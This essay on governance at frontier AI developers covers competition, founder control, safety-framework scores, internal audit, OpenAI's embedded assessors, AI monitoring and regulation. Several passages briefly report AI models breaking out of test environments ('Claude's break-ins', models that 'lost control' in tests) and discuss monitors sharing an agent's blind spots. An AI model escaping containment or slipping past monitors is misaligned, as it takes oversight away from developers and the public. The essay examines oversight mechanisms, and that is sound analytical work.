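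In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for coordination in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed. In September, Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside each developer, coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to Semafor, Amodei and Hassabis had both suggested earlier in the year that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

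These statements are good evidence of what the leaders believe, or at least want others to believe. But blaming competitors is also convenient for an executive who wants to go fast anyway. Coxon warned that people were using an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify speed. A Fudan University analysis describes Anthropic's slowdown proposals as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. That may be partly true, although a binding agreement would also restrict Anthropic.

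A stronger objection is that companies under similar pressure have chosen differently, so competition leaves leaders some room to choose. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, and Meta and OpenAI later held back models of their own. xAI, by contrast, launched Grok 4 a day after a public failure. Anthropic released its Claude 4 models and a long safety report on the same day in May 2025, shortly after Google had published a safety report late.

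The differences do not closely match the companies' formal structures, though. Zuckerberg delayed a model even though he answered to no outside body. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with special oversight bodies, both lost control of models in tests. They also published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong, so xAI may look safer than it is because it has disclosed less. The pressure on the companies was also never exactly equal, because a company with a strong lead or plenty of other income can delay a release more easily than a struggling one.

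Competition and weak internal checks can also make each other worse. In the example with two developers, a leader who underestimates the chance of an accident will value continuing at even more than 8, and may refuse a joint pause that would benefit him. His rivals then have to decide whether to keep up, so one badly governed company can put pressure on better governed ones. Anthropic said it was preparing for this situation when it dropped its pledge.

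### Whether control by one person is safer

Some people think an AI developer is safer under one person's control because that person can order a halt. Zuckerberg can refuse a bad bargain among factions, like the one in the vote-trading example, and does not have to persuade impatient investors. A founder who controls the votes can also accept a bad year that might get a hired chief executive fired.

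The difficulty is that the same person can also decide to proceed. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month. He may have sincerely wanted everyone to pause and still decided to compete if they would not, but his fear of the technology did not stop him from founding a company to develop it.

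Control by one person also makes a company's conduct more variable, as Adams and colleagues found for share returns. Suppose the right delay for a dangerous model is six months, and leaders' judgements average six months with a standard deviation of three. One leader acting alone has about a 5% chance of choosing a delay of less than a month. If three people judge independently and the company uses their average, that chance falls to about 0.2%, and the chance of delaying far too long also falls.

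The gap is larger across an industry. If five developers each depend on one leader, the chance that at least one releases the model within a month is about 22%, compared with about 1% if each depends on a group of three. These figures again assume independent judgements. A dangerous release by a single company can harm everyone, so the public should be more concerned about the least cautious leader than reassured by the average one.

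A leader also has to know that something is wrong before he can stop it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in, and giving Amodei more votes would not have made that faster. Staff may even be slower to bring bad news to someone who can dismiss them and cannot be outvoted.

The case for one-person control is therefore strongest in an emergency, when a company needs someone who can halt a training run within minutes. Developers could let any of several people stop a run but require two or three to agree before it resumes.

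## The checks that exist on paper, and whether they bind

Most developers publish a safety framework that describes when they will add safeguards and who decides. A company can word its framework so loosely that no decision would break it, or word it well but not give the people who must apply it the information they need. Researchers have studied the wording of these frameworks closely, but know much less about whether companies follow them.

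### How the safety frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. Each of the 780 scores comes with a supporting quotation and an explanation, so readers can see why a company lost marks.

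Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer. The right-hand column below shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
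| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented. If that is right, weak governance rules are harder to excuse than weak risk analysis, because a competitor has usually already written a better rule.

The twelve companies' oversight scores vary widely. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic described a clear oversight body beyond its board. It also scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, where the median was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

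Stelling and colleagues scored written policies, and they acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, without rating its quality. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety and Security Committee, but the committee's role in the 2026 pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is still unknown. A company can also do more than it has committed to in writing. Meta's delay of a Muse model, for example, would add nothing to its score if the delay rested only on Mark Zuckerberg's judgement.

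The scores also go out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored 34%, and by July it had revised the new one four times. The new framework would probably lose marks for dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause, and might gain some for requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain risk reports. Anthropic's board also now has a safety and risk committee, but this would improve the score only if the framework described it.

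Vague wording may matter more than any single missing oversight body. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. If a company promises to pause when a risk is severe and a pause is appropriate, its leaders can always say that one condition was not met. An outsider with access to the records could more easily check whether the company kept a promise that nobody would use a model internally until the committee had approved it in writing.

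Precise rules have drawbacks when the science is immature. A threshold based on a poor test may force a pointless pause or let a dangerous model through, and a strict rule can discourage candour, as Anthropic's old pledge did. But these objections apply mainly to rules about what a model can do. They apply less to rules about who decides, who may refuse and who must be told, which a company can write without better science.

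### How internal audit would work

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had no regular source of information that he did not influence. Most large listed companies have a department that could have helped, called internal audit, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how a developer could set one up. In outline, it would work like this:

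1. A chief audit executive runs the department and reports directly to the board, so the managers under review do not control what the directors hear.
2. The auditors list the company's main risks, and the people, systems and rules that are meant to control them.
3. The chief audit executive proposes which of these to examine over the coming months, and the board approves the plan.
4. The auditors collect evidence by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing systems.
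5. They report what they found to the board. Normally the managers responsible agree to a remedy and a deadline, and the auditors return to see whether it worked. If managers choose to live with a risk that the chief audit executive considers too high, the directors should hear about that as well.

If a developer requires every test of hacking ability to run without an internet connection, auditors could pick 30 tests at random and try to reach an outside website from each. If 5% of the tests had a connection, the auditors would have a 79% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰), or 95% if they checked 59 tests. Such an audit might have caught the mistake behind Claude's break-ins in 2026, but an outside company had built those tests, so Anthropic's contract would have had to give the auditors access.

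Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit: of the model, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and of governance (such as who can override a safety decision). A model audit gives the most direct evidence of whether the model is dangerous, but it needs scarce experts and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. A governance audit costs less and stays valid longer. It can show that a committee approved a release without seeing the test results, but it can't show whether the model was dangerous.

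The auditors' access could range from policies and organisation charts to incident records, interviews, logs and source code. More access produces better evidence but gives more people a chance to leak secrets. A developer could limit that risk by letting auditors read sensitive material only in a secure room or for a fixed period. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal chief who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then give its own staff the most sensitive access and still use experts whose careers do not depend on it. Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues report that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so about three would take place between audits.

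Experience elsewhere suggests that internal audit departments can work if they are good and somebody on the board will listen. In a 2015 study of American companies, Matthew Ege found less misconduct by managers where internal auditors were more competent, after allowing for the quality of the board and the outside auditor. Honest managers may be more willing to hire good auditors, so the study does not prove that the auditors prevented misconduct.

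In 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal auditors at the telecommunications company WorldCom found that executives had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. The board soon dismissed Sullivan, but the company went bankrupt the following month. Internal audit did much worse at Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts customers had not asked for. An investigation for the bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that the auditors had generally judged the relevant controls effective.

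Auditors cannot stop a release themselves. Cooper succeeded because the audit committee could act on what she told it. At Meta or SpaceX, the same report would go to directors who can't overrule the founder, although they could no longer claim they hadn't known.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal models, data or staff. The idea gained support after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught that attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

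On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower task than METR had proposed |
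| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, without payment |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is a considerable improvement on the summer's investigation. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The new assessors can use unreleased models, training records and monitoring data. OpenAI described these in its announcement as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", ITPro reported.

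The limits on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help investigators find blind spots. The only engineer who saw a model behave strangely may not be on the approved list.

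Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish an engineer's claim, for example that a manager ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

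OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers by mid-October, apparently for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three now say the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Former employees may resent the company, but the dismissals, whatever their cause, give remaining staff reason to be careful with assessors.

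OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that a company under investigation should not approve the investigators. Some screening is reasonable when outsiders will handle valuable secrets, but once assessors have passed that screening, protecting secrets is a weaker reason for the company to choose whom they interview.

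In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering one part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plan, that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen's answer shows that the run is important, but examining one run cannot reveal whether models misbehaved elsewhere. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not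 reach a conclusion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints there directly. This access to the committee may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would receive evidence that OpenAI's managers had not edited.

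Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A follow-up by Transluce in early 2027 should come closer by looking at how test results affect release decisions. Until then, the assessors may learn a lot about OpenAI's models but not whether anyone can stop Altman from releasing one.

Anthropic promised employee-level access first, and Altman made his promise in response. Outside scrutiny has already had some effect at Anthropic, which discovered one of Claude's break-ins while collecting records for METR. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027 and created a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research. An assessor could verify the wait by comparing the dates when training ended and research use began. But neither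 company made its promise to anyone who could enforce it, so Anthropic could narrow its own, as OpenAI did.

### How little people review

The people who exercise these checks increasingly depend on AI to learn what is happening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) concludes from public sources that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But people see very little of the activity behind those decisions. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand records, so people read roughly one in a million or fewer.

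Reading only a tiny share of the records can be reasonable, because most are harmless and a good monitor picks out the worst. But the monitors are also AI models, and they may miss problems that the agents' developers failed to anticipate. A monitor that shares the blind spots of the agent it watches is like the second reviewer in Sah and Stiglitz's model who only copies the first. Developers could estimate how much the monitors miss by having people also read a random sample of the records that no monitor flagged.

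Pistillo and colleagues all work at Apollo, which offers its own monitoring tool and so has an interest in persuading people that the problem is serious. But their figures come largely from what Anthropic and OpenAI chose to disclose. The two companies measure different things, so it is hard to tell which one monitors more closely.

### Whether profit wears the checks down

All these arrangements also have to hold when the company's goals change. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review (2025), argues that pressure for profit tends to erode corporate structures designed to serve the public, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

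The idea of amoral drift comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who showed in 2017 how a company can become less public-spirited than its shareholders. Suppose a share is worth $100 while a company keeps an expensive safeguard and $110 if it drops it, and each of many small shareholders would give up $20 to keep the safeguard. They would all vote to keep it, because a shareholder whose vote decided the matter would gain $10 by dropping it and lose something he values at $20. Suppose a bidder who plans to drop the safeguard then offers $105 a share. A shareholder who sees only a 1% chance that his sale will decide the outcome compares a $5 gain with an expected loss of 20 cents, so he sells, and so do the others.

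Many of the OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman faced a similar choice, because one more signature among hundreds would hardly have changed the result.

OpenAI's restructuring soon tested the argument. When the note appeared, SoftBank, a major investor, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Profit pressure did not decide the most important issue, which was who appoints the directors. The nonprofit kept that power because the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the company's original plan. Profit pressure did shape other parts of the new structure, which removed the old cap on investors' returns.

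The check held largely because the officials enforcing it owned no shares and could take OpenAI to court. In Denmark, foundations have controlled companies such as Carlsberg for generations, and Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies survived longer than others. A public authority supervises those foundations too. Drift is therefore not inevitable, but these examples give little reason to trust a structure that only the company's own directors can defend.

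A company can also keep a governance structure while dropping what the structure was meant to protect. Anthropic's Trust gained its board majority before the company sold shares to the public, but the Trust was already in place when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Anthropic's stated reasons were more about competition than profit, although the two are hard to separate when companies compete for customers.

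### Rules from outside

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissal of its safety researchers shows the danger of this approach.

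The accord has had some influence, since OpenAI cited it when announcing the embedded assessments. But Mowshowitz notes that the company mentioned its commitment in the accord to independent assessments, not Altman's promise of employee-like access. The commitment to independent assessments is much easier to keep, and a company that can choose between two promises will tend to be judged by the weaker one if nobody objects.

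California's law has more force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its recent rate of revenue. And punishing a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write vaguer ones, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the rules must contain.

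Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which sets criteria for their risk management frameworks. Signatories must also make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessment, so a company could meet the requirement with a weak internal audit department.

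Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report illegal emissions as legal, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging whether a developer can control its agents, but auditors of AI companies would have the same reason to please a client who can replace them.

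An audit also needs to have consequences, because managers can ignore a report that goes only to them. A law could instead require the auditor to send serious findings to the board and a regulator, and forbid a release until the company has dealt with them. That would cause delays, and a poor auditor could block a safe model. Legislators could limit both problems by reserving the power to block releases for the most dangerous capabilities and allowing a quick appeal. If releases keep to the pace that Gomez and colleagues describe, three or four more major models will come out before the first Illinois audits begin.
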